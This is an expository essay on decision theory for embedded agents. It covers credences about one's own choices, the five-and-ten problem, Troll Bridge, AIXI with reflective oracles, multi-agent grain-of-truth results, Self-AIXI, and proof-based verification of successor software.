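Their best-known argument is about betting. A standard way to measure an agent's credence in a sentence is to ask how much it would pay for a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Suppose the robot values turning left at $3 and turning right at nothing, and someone offers to sell it a bet for 90 cents that pays $1 if it turns left. The robot now has four options.

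| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | $3.10 | $3.00 |
| Turn right | −$0.90 | $0 |

Buying the bet and turning left is the robot's best option at any price below $1. The price it will pay shows only that it prefers to turn left, not that its credence in turning left is 1, because it would pay the same price whether it had started out 60% or 95% confident of turning left.

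In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that if the robot is absolutely certain that it will turn left, then turning right is no longer a serious possibility for it, and so not an option. The rule "choose the better option" then has nothing to rule out. Levi claims that an agent that wants its principles of choice to rule out any options should not use credences about its own options to calculate expected values, and that these credences have no other use. He doesn't claim that they are contradictory.

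The best answer comes from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who argued in 2002 that credences and betting prices differ whenever the offer of a bet affects the event. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) gives the example of falling asleep. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. We would not conclude that he has no credence about falling asleep. Similarly, the bet on turning left gives the robot another reason to turn left. Levi replied that anyone who prices the bet separately from the choice is no longer treating the choice as open. Even if he is right, that only shows that bets are a bad way to measure this credence.

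Hájek also answers the argument that the rule would have nothing to rule out. An agent can be certain that it will choose the best option without knowing which option is best, which is normal for a machine whose calculations take time. The robot is also still able to turn right even if it is certain that it won't.

Hájek answers Spohn's second argument, that credences about one's own options play no role in deciding, by pointing to theories in which they do. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent starts with credences about its options and uses them to calculate expected payoffs. It then raises its credence in any option that does better than the credence-weighted average, and repeats. Suppose a supervisor can predict the robot well and parks a trolley in the corridor she expects it to take. A clear corridor is worth 10 and a blocked one 0. If the robot's credence that it will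 turn left is 0.7, it expects the trolley to be on the left with probability 0.7. Turning left has an expected payoff of 3 and turning right 7, so the robot raises its credence that it will turn right. If it makes these adjustments small enough, it settles at 1/2, where both turns have an expected payoff of 5.

James M. Joyce also accepts such credences, but thinks a deliberating agent is free to ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. He calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". The trolley example counts somewhat against this view, because the robot's credence about its turn is also evidence about where the trolley is. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova also treats the thesis as a claim about whether using such evidence is rational, and argues that Hájek overlooks its most plausible version.

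Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that much of the dispute is about words. While a satellite navigation system is recalculating, its old route may still be in memory, but the driver should not follow it. A deliberating agent's earlier credence about its choice is similarly out of use, and whether we still call it a credence matters little. They also identify a deeper reason for the gap. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your state of mind. In the same way, if someone asks what you are going to do and you have not decided, you think about what to do, so "What will I do?" becomes "What should I do?"

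Liu and Price allow that an agent could carry a phone that predicts its choices, and that we could count the phone as part of the agent. A robot could similarly have a forecasting module, and other modules could use the forecast, for instance to signal a turn. The danger is that the agent also uses the forecast when comparing its options.

### The five-and-ten problem

This can happen even in a trivial choice. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's code. Let A be the agent's action and U its payoff. The world returns U = 10 if A = 10, and U = 5 if A = 5. The agent compares its actions as follows:

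1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

Since taking the 10 really does pay more, we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. But consider the sentence

P: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

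The agent's theory contains enough arithmetic to reason about both programs, and it can prove the following.

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the search finds a proof of P, or of another sentence that favours the 5, so A = 5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A is 5, "A = 10" is false. An implication with a false antecedent is true, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true.
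4. So P is true.

The theory has proved that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds this proof and takes the 5. (Because the search has a limit, this strictly requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

The agent's theorems are all true, so more reasoning would not reveal a mistake in them. Because the agent takes the 5, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000". The agent goes wrong by treating "if A = 10 then U = 0" as the counterfactual "if I took the 10, I would get nothing". The theorem means only that either the agent doesn't take the 10 or it gets nothing, and the agent makes this true by not taking the 10.

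Frank Ramsey noticed this peculiarity in 1929. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses a passage in which he treats "If I do p, q will result" as "Either not-p or q", but adds that this differs from an ordinary "either … or" because the agent can make one of its parts true or false. If someone else had already taken the 5, we could harmlessly deduce that either they didn't take the 10 or they got nothing; the deduction is harmful only to an agent that is still deciding.

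An agent that reasons with probabilities has a similar problem. To find the probability of a given payoff if it takes the 10, it would normally divide the probability that it takes the 10 and gets that payoff by the probability that it takes the 10. If it is certain that it will take the 5, both probabilities are 0, so the result is undefined.

People rarely make this mistake. Someone who knows they will take the 10 may think they would have to be blind to take the 5, but they still see that the 5 is worth less. Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs an account of counterpossibles, which are claims about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. If an agent's code implies that it takes the 5, any claim about what would happen if it took the 10 is a counterpossible.

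### Four repairs

One repair, known as the chicken rule, is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Suppose the theory proved "if A = 10 then U = 0". The world's code also lets it prove "if A = 10 then U = 10", and the two together imply that A is not 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10. The theory could verify this by following the agent's program, so it would also prove that A = 10 and be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, it never proves that taking the 10 pays nothing, and the agent takes the 10. If the agent only searches for proofs up to some length, the search for the chicken rule has to cover slightly longer proofs than the search for payoffs, because deriving "A is not 10" from the payoff proofs takes a few extra lines.

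Another suggestion is for the agent to search for proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first comparison it finds. In the simple world above, the proofs that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10 are very short, so the agent takes the 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs are also short, and hardly get longer when the world becomes more complicated. If we replace the world with a much longer program that provably returns the same payoffs, the proofs of what each choice pays may take many pages, while the spurious proof only has to show that the agent doesn't take the 10 and can skip most of the world's code.

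A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program eventually stops. An unlimited search for a proof is an ordinary program, so an agent with this device could find out at once whether a given sentence has a proof. The order of the search and its time limit would no longer matter. The original agent would still take the 5, though, because the argument from Löb's theorem works even better for unlimited searches. The oracle only helps if the agent also follows the chicken rule. The agent also can't predict its choice by running the oracle on itself, because an agent that uses the oracle is not an ordinary program.

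The last repair is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random. An agent that has sometimes taken the 10 has evidence that doing so pays 10. This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

An agent that is a little uncertain about its action can still make the mistake of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a robot always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect turning right to go badly, since a robot with damaged circuits does many things badly. If this expectation is why it always turns left, it has made the mistake with probabilities instead of proofs.

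Exploration can also give the wrong answer. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go well because nobody could have predicted it, but a policy of stealing would cost the agent the job.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a harder test. Abram Demski describes it in *Troll Bridge* and credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. A troll lives under a bridge and will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a similar world, in which one action is worth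 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other is always worth 5.

We can give the agent the chicken rule and a halting oracle, so that it has no time limit:

1. If Peano Arithmetic proves that I won't cross, cross.
2. If it proves that I won't stay, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest provable payoff, and stay unless crossing is better.

Now we reason in Peano Arithmetic. Suppose it proves "if I cross, I get −10" and the agent crosses anyway. The agent must have crossed by rule 1 or rule 3.

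- If it used rule 1, Peano Arithmetic proves that it doesn't cross.
- If it used rule 3, Peano Arithmetic proves that crossing pays more than 0. Since it also proves that crossing pays −10, it again proves that the agent doesn't cross.

In both cases, rule 1 makes the agent cross, and Peano Arithmetic can verify this. So Peano Arithmetic proves both that the agent crosses and that the agent doesn't, which makes the theory inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

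This shows that the statement "if I cross, I get −10" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable. The agent therefore doesn't cross, although, if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the bridge would have been safe.

Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it cannot prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, because the agent is reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

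The probabilistic version is more troubling. The agent crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying, and otherwise maximises its expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing. An agent that is 99% sure this won't happen should value crossing at about 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the same kind of proof makes it certain that crossing has a payoff of −10, so it stays. It would stay even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a point, so caution doesn't explain its choice.

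Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as dumb. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, before it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and never chooses to cross again. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't reason this way, so it keeps crossing if it starts out expecting the crossing to go well.

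Some readers of the post defended the agent's refusal to cross. They argued that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, in which case its logic would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. A player shouldn't reject a move on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and then go on to lose. The player first has to work out where the move leads, without assuming that whoever makes it is incompetent. This reply is more convincing for the probabilistic agent, which could have treated the crossing as a good gamble.

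| Repair | Five-and-ten problem | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule | Takes the 10 if its theory is consistent | Stays, certain that crossing would be a disaster |
| Shortest proofs first | Takes the 10 in a simple world, but may take the 5 in a complicated one | Fails, according to Demski, who says the problem was invented as a counterexample to this approach |
| Halting oracle | Takes the 5 unless it also follows the chicken rule | Stays, even with the chicken rule |
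| Forced exploration | Can learn that the 10 pays 10 | Stops choosing to cross once it finds the proof |

An agent that reasons about proofs still doesn't cross the bridge under any of the repairs. But dropping the chicken rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action should equal its expectations given that it takes the action. If they differ, someone can sell the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose money. He still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning", because agents that follow this advice do silly things there.

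### What the agent can say about all its plans

An agent can still describe every plan on a finite list as open to it and work out what each would lead to. It can also say "I will choose whichever plan I judge to be best", as long as it has not yet worked out which one that is. Once it has compared all the plans, it can conclude which one it will choose, because no comparison still depends on that conclusion.

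While an agent is still comparing plans, it must not assume that it has a proof of which one it will choose. Such a proof would also show that it won't choose any of the others, so it could prove every statement of the form "if I choose this other plan, the result will be such-and-such". Intermediate credences about its choice, including those of an agent that learns a model of its own policy, are safer because they don't make every such statement true. But the probabilistic agent at the bridge still misjudges the plan of crossing, even though it has no proof of its choice when it begins to deliberate.

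## Can an agent include itself among its hypotheses about the world?

So far the robot has known its own program. A robot that learns from observation could instead learn about itself the same way it learns about blocks. One of its hypotheses would be "the world contains a program that reasons as I do." The standard theory of ideal learning leaves this hypothesis out, and researchers have had to change the theory to include it.

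The ideal learner in that theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program can simulate. An environment ν gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the robot's actions so far. AIXI gives ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and predicts with the weighted sum

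ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν.

It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, after planning over every sequence of actions and observations that could follow.

The weights guarantee that AIXI learns. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and has a 20-bit program. Then ξ always gives the observations so far a total probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. This total at least halves each time AIXI gives the correct next observation a probability of 1/2 or less, so that can happen at most 20 times, however long AIXI runs.

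But no program can compute AIXI's predictions. If one could, a program like the contrarian one at the fork could run it and always produce whichever of two observations AIXI assigned the lower probability. That would be a computable environment that AIXI never learned to predict, which contradicts the guarantee. So a world whose events depend on the choices of an AIXI inside it is not generally computable, and AIXI's hypotheses don't include such worlds.

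Practical versions have a similar gap. If a robot tests every model of the world that runs in under a second, testing them all takes longer than a second, so the robot's own program is too slow to be one of the models. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why more computing power doesn't help. A device that could compute the ideal predictions for ordinary environments would make possible new environments that use the device, and it could not compute the ideal predictions for those.

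### Treating actions as part of the data

AIXI also treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because the agent assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The paper studies the most direct fix, an agent called joint AIXI, which predicts actions and observations together as one sequence produced by one program.

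Joint AIXI can fail in one of the simplest possible environments, a screen that shows the robot's last action. Ordinary AIXI quickly learns what the screen does. For some sequences of actions, however, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct displays shrinks to zero. The proof uses a 2011 theorem of Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that the probability it gives to the correct even bits never settles at 1. A hypothesis that always predicts the screen correctly can lose its weight to hypotheses that predict the actions better.

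One remedy is to rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1. They can fall short because some of the programs behind them never produce a next bit. If the probabilities of 0 and 1 are only 0.6 and 0.1, for example, each is divided by their total, 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI then learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions are taken. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions itself, since the proof lets an adversary choose them.

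### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

Predicting AIXI takes more computing power than any of its hypotheses has. A reflective oracle removes this difference by giving the agent and the programs in its hypotheses the same hypothetical device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define it through queries of the form (M, p). Here M is a program that can flip coins and query the oracle, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. If M is certain to stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle O follows three rules:

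- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O returns 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O returns 0.
- If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, O may return either, and may choose at random.

Let M be the program that queries O with (M, 1/2) and returns the opposite of O's answer. If O returns 1 with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose q is less than 1/2. Then M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so O must always return 1, and q is 1.
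2. Suppose q is greater than 1/2. Then M returns 1 with probability less than 1/2, so O must always return 0, and q is 0.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so q is 1/2. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows O to answer at random.

If the query is (M, 0.8) instead, O has to return 1 on 20% of calls, so that M returns 1 on 80% of them.

Later definitions also cover programs that may never stop. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. O answers as if the endless runs also returned 0 or 1, so it treats M as returning 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

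A program can use O to find, to any precision, the probability that another program returns 1. It compares the probability with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But in general it can't tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2 or very slightly more, because O may give the same answer in both cases. The robot that knew its own credences only to within open intervals had the same kind of limitation.

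### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof also resembles the one for those credences. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that covers programs with more than two possible outputs. The proof for two outputs is as follows.

1. Start with a guess. It gives each query a probability that O returns 1, and each program, at each stage of its run, a probability that it will end up returning 1.
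2. Revise the guess about O. If the guessed probability for M is above p, O must return 1 to (M, p). If it is below p, O must return 0. If it equals p, any probability is allowed.
3. Revise the guess about each program by looking one step ahead. If the program stops, use what it returns. If it flips a coin or queries O, average the guesses for the two ways it could continue.
4. For every guess, the allowed revisions form a non-empty set that includes all weighted averages of its members, and limits of guesses and their revisions also fit the rules. Kakutani's theorem then says that some guess is one of its own allowed revisions. That guess describes a reflective oracle.

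Step 4 requires random answers. If O always had to give a fixed answer, only the values 0 and 1 would be allowed at p, not their average.

This proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a search procedure for one. At stage k, the search picks approximate answers to the first k queries, then runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check that the answers don't violate the rules. If it can't extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search changes each answer only finitely many times. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that approach the right answer, though we may never be able to tell how close they are.

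Reflective oracles therefore can't be used to solve the halting problem. If they could, a program could use the solution to calculate how the limit-computable oracle would answer a query about the program itself. It could then do the opposite with certainty, and random answers would no longer prevent the contradiction.

### Learning the rule the screen follows

A reflective oracle solves the problem of the screen that copies the robot's actions. Kusum considers a predictor whose hypotheses are all the programs with access to the oracle, including the predictor itself. She proves that it learns any computable rule about selected observations, even if no computable process generates the rest.

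The proof compares the predictor with a modified copy that predicts the screen will show the last action and agrees with the predictor about everything else. Since a program with access to O can compute the predictor's forecasts, the copy is also one of the hypotheses, say with weight 2⁻³⁰. The predictor must then give the data at least 2⁻³⁰ times the probability that the copy does. They differ only about the screen, where the copy is always right, so the predictor can give the correct display a probability of 1/2 or less at most 30 times. The argument doesn't work for ordinary universal prediction, because none of the hypotheses there can compute the forecasts that the copy needs.

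Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only a range, such as "the corridor is blocked with a probability between 10% and 30%". If such a rule is true, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach its range. The robot can therefore learn part of how the world works without a complete model of the rest, including its own actions.

### The grain of truth problem

A robot may also share the world with other robots that are learning about it. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each choosing the best response to its beliefs about the others. They assumed that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to what the others actually do. They showed that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

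Beliefs that satisfy this condition are hard to find. If the players have beliefs over some class of policies, their best responses have to belong to the class too. Leike and colleagues give a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect at every step. For each t, the class contains the policy "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". It also contains the policy that defects only if the other player does. The best response to any beliefs over this class is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That policy is also in the class. But adding "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can put the best response outside the class.

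Larger classes have the problems described earlier. No prior can give every policy positive probability, because there are uncountably many. A prior can cover all the computable policies, but the best response to it need not be computable.

Leike and colleagues use the class of policies that a program can compute with access to a fixed reflective oracle O. This class contains every computable policy, and it meets the condition for three reasons.

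**The class can be listed.** A program can list all programs with access to O. O fills in an action wherever one of them would run forever, so every program on the list gives a policy, which is not true of a list of ordinary programs.

**O can still handle beliefs over the class.** To update its beliefs, a player has to divide by the probability it gave to the history so far. Wyeth and colleagues construct a program that obtains its own code and uses O to look up this probability. The program never runs itself, so it doesn't get caught in a loop.

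**The best response is in the class.** Suppose the robot can turn left or right, with expected payoffs V(left) and V(right) between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

(V(left) − V(right) + 1) / 2.

The robot queries O with (E, 1/2) and turns left if the answer is 1. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.4, E returns 1 with probability 0.65, so the robot turns left. If the payoffs are equal, O may answer at random, and either turn is a best response. Without O, the robot could calculate both payoffs to more and more decimal places and never find out whether they were equal.

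Fallenstein and colleagues had already used this query to show that agents with a shared reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium in a single game. For example, suppose one robot wants to take the same corridor as a second robot, which wants to take a different one. If the second robot turned left with probability 0.6, the first would always turn left, and the second would then always turn right. The only consistent outcome is that each turns left with probability 0.5. Their agents predict the result of each action by substituting it into a model of the world. This avoids the five-and-ten problem, but the designer has to supply a model in which the substitution makes sense.

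The policy D, which is missing from every list of computable policies that always act, belongs to this class. When there are two actions, D responds to history number n by querying O for the action policy n is more likely to take there, then taking the other. If D is policy k, then on history number k it queries O about itself, gets a random answer, and turns left half the time. D also helps explain why the solution doesn't contradict earlier impossibility theorems by John Nachbar. One of his conditions is that for every policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions the first policy has a reasonable chance of taking. D violates this condition because, whenever policy n is deterministic, D never takes the same action as policy n on history number n.

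Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem. The 2016 paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions could be met, but did not construct the class of policies or prove the result. It also said that each player must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. The later paper proves that Bayesian players with a shared oracle approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game they know.

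If the players don't know the game, Bayesian reasoning may not be enough for them to play well. Leike and colleagues imagine two players who each choose a side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and so wins only a third of the time. The second player could do better, but its prior makes it nearly certain that any other policy would lead to zero reward forever, so it never tries one and never learns that this is false.

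Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. If every player does this, then in any computable game the probability that a given player is playing close to a best response approaches 1. The players' policies can be limit-computable. However, the players don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

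### Predicting one's own policy

AIXI plans its whole future before every action. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces this planning with a prediction of what it will do. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, alongside its mixture of environments, ξ. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how the agent reweights the policies according to how well each predicted the agent's actions. To choose its next action, the agent calculates the expected reward of each option, assuming it will then act as ζ predicts.

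For example, suppose turning right is worth 6, while turning left leads to a second fork with one branch worth 10 and the other worth nothing. AIXI would turn left and plan to take the better branch. If Self-AIXI thinks it is equally likely to take either branch, it values turning left at 5 and turns right. It would have taken the branch worth 10 at the second fork, but if it never goes there, it may never correct its mistaken view of itself.

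Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, but they assumed that its mixture of policies includes its own, without constructing a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a class with a reflective oracle. If the policies and environments all use the same oracle, there is a version of Self-AIXI whose policy is in its own mixture. This agent can therefore be uncertain about what it will do without ruling out the policy it actually follows.

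This doesn't show that Self-AIXI acts well, because the original argument also assumes that the agent behaves reasonably in situations it never reaches. Wyeth and colleagues leave that assumption aside and write that nobody has shown it to hold for any choice of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, and argues that it would then approach nearly optimal behaviour without such assumptions. In the example above, random turns would eventually take the robot to the second fork.

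### Agent and environment as one prediction problem

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so it can't use what it learns about one to update its beliefs about the other. This is a mistake if the environment contains a copy of the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent beliefs about whole universes. A universe is a single process that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, including the behaviour of any other agents. Joint AIXI also predicted actions and observations together, but its hypotheses did not include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to include the agent's behaviour among its hypotheses.

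If the agent favours universes with short programs, it will expect other agents to resemble it to some degree. A program for a universe with two copies of the same robot only has to describe the robot once, so it is shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated robots. The agent can then use what it knows about itself to predict other agents and treat its own choice as evidence about their choices.

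This changes what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two robots get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the first robot treats the second's choice as independent of its own, defecting is better whatever the second does. Now suppose the first robot thinks there is a probability r that the second will make the same choice. Its expected payoff is 3r if it cooperates and r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r, if it defects. Cooperating is better if r is greater than 5/7, or about 71%, as it is against an exact copy, where r is 1.

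Meulemans and colleagues accept this reasoning, which is known as evidential decision theory. Its critics object that the robot's choice doesn't cause the other robot's, so the correlation between them should not count as a reason to cooperate. This is the same disagreement as whether a deliberating agent may use evidence about what it is likely to do, and a better theory of prediction does not settle it.

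They prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because Bayesian learning only corrects beliefs about what happens. An agent that wrongly expects cooperation to go badly may never cooperate, and so never find out that it was wrong. The agent with the penny was in a similar position.

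### What these agents take for granted

With a reflective oracle, an agent can consistently include itself and its equals among its hypotheses. But the theorems that show this assume agents with unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the main and serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle. Limit-computability makes approximation possible in principle, and they count this as an advantage over ordinary AIXI, which may be harder to compute. However, an agent that had to act by a deadline would not know whether its approximate answers were accurate, a problem logical inductors share.

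The results also depend on which oracle the agents use. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Both keeping left, both keeping right, and each choosing at random with equal probability are all Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the robots play each of these equilibria under some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore settles part of a coordination problem that real robots would have to solve themselves. An oracle can also contain arbitrary information, because there is freedom in which outputs it assigns to programs that never stop. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle works for all of them.

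They find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The assumption is easier to justify within a single agent, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. The environment doesn't have to contain a real oracle, as long as the agent's hypotheses include the environment's behaviour.

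Wyeth and Hutter also say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement. A real robot might install new software to reason faster or make fewer mistakes. An agent with unlimited time to think gains nothing from a faster program, so these theorems give it no reason to build a successor, and a slower robot can't use them to decide which successors to accept.

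## Why can an agent not simply trust successors that reason as it does?

A robot with limited time has good reasons to replace its software with something faster or cleverer, but it should first check that the new software won't make things worse. A robot that acts only on proofs cannot prove this from the fact that the new software reasons by the same rules as the old, even though it already relies on those rules.

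### Judging a machine you cannot predict

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played much better chess than its programmers. They could not have predicted its moves, because anyone able to predict them could have played equally well. But *Vingean reflection*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the programmers still had good reason to believe the program would be trying to win, whatever it played, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations.

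A robot judging a more capable successor is in the same position as the programmers. It has to reason about the successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. In a 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The robot can still predict its successor in easy cases, just as a beginner can predict a grandmaster's only legal move. For everything else, it needs general statements such as "for every observation, the new software's action will be safe", in which the successor's actions appear only inside a quantifier.

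The usual theory of rational choice is inconsistent with this principle. An agent that maximises expected utility has to put a value on each option, including building a particular successor. The theory assumes that the agent knows all the consequences of its information, so the agent would already know what the successor would do in every situation.

### A suggester and a verifier

AIXI takes for granted that its future selves will keep choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), instead study an agent that treats its future versions as one more part of the world. It has to convince itself that they will behave well. Their agent has three components:

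- The **fallback** gives a default action for every observation, such as standing still.
- The **suggester** is intelligent but not fully trusted. It proposes an action, along with a proof in a formal theory T that the action is at least as good as the fallback.
- The **verifier** checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the robot takes the suggested action, and otherwise it uses the fallback.

Let EU(o, a) be the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, and let f(o) be the fallback action. The suggester then has to prove

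EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

The robot never has to calculate these numbers. It only needs a definition of EU, which contains its model of the world, so that it can prove things about EU.

If T is sound, this robot is never worse off in expectation than with the fallback, however strange its suggester is. Standing still will achieve little, but is unlikely to do much damage, and the suggester may find something better.

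In this model, an action includes both what the robot does with its arm and what program it runs next. Installing new software and keeping the old software are therefore both actions, and they need the same kind of proof.

Now suppose the suggester proposes an action a that installs a successor of the same design, perhaps with a faster suggester. The successor has its own fallback f′ and checks proofs in a theory T′. Let π′(o′) be the action it will take after observation o′, and let EU′ be the expected utilities at that point. To approve the successor, the robot wants to prove that

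for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

This says that the successor will never do worse than its own fallback. As the Vingean principle requires, it doesn't say which actions the successor will take. The robot would like to prove it, and then approve the successor, by the following steps in T:

1. For every o′, either T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′), or π′(o′) is f′(o′). This follows from the successor's code, since its verifier accepts nothing else.
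2. **If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.**
3. So for every o′, π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′).
4. If the successor always used its fallback, installing it would be at least as good as the robot's own fallback now. This is an assumption about the environment.
5. So installing the successor is at least as good as the robot's fallback.

Step 2 assumes that provable statements are true. The other steps only require the robot to understand its successor's code and its environment. (The full model also includes a chance that something interferes with the robot before its next observation, which does not affect the argument.)

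The robot's designers rely on the same assumption when they decide that the robot itself is safe to switch on. They believe that T is sound, so they expect any action that passes the verifier to be at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares want the robot to be able to use this argument about a successor of the same design.

### What happens when they share a theory

The natural choice is for the robot and its successor to use the same theory, so that T′ is T. A designer could then add step 2 to T as an axiom.

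But by Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ. Here φ is "action a′ is at least as good as the fallback after observation o′". So T proves this for every action and every observation, including "knocking over the tower is at least as good as standing still". These statements can all be true only if the new fallback is the worst possible policy. The suggester can therefore get any action past the verifier.

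Adding an axiom of this kind for every statement would make T inconsistent. Limiting the axioms to statements about safety doesn't help, because T would then prove every such statement, whether or not it is true.

Suppose instead that the robot and its successor both use ZFC, the standard theory of sets, in which mathematicians can formalise almost all of their work. Mathematicians generally believe that ZFC is consistent, but ZFC doesn't prove step 2, so the robot can't use the argument to approve any successor of its own design, even one with the same code. If its fallback is to shut down, it will shut down, because it can't show that keeping its present software running would be at least as good.

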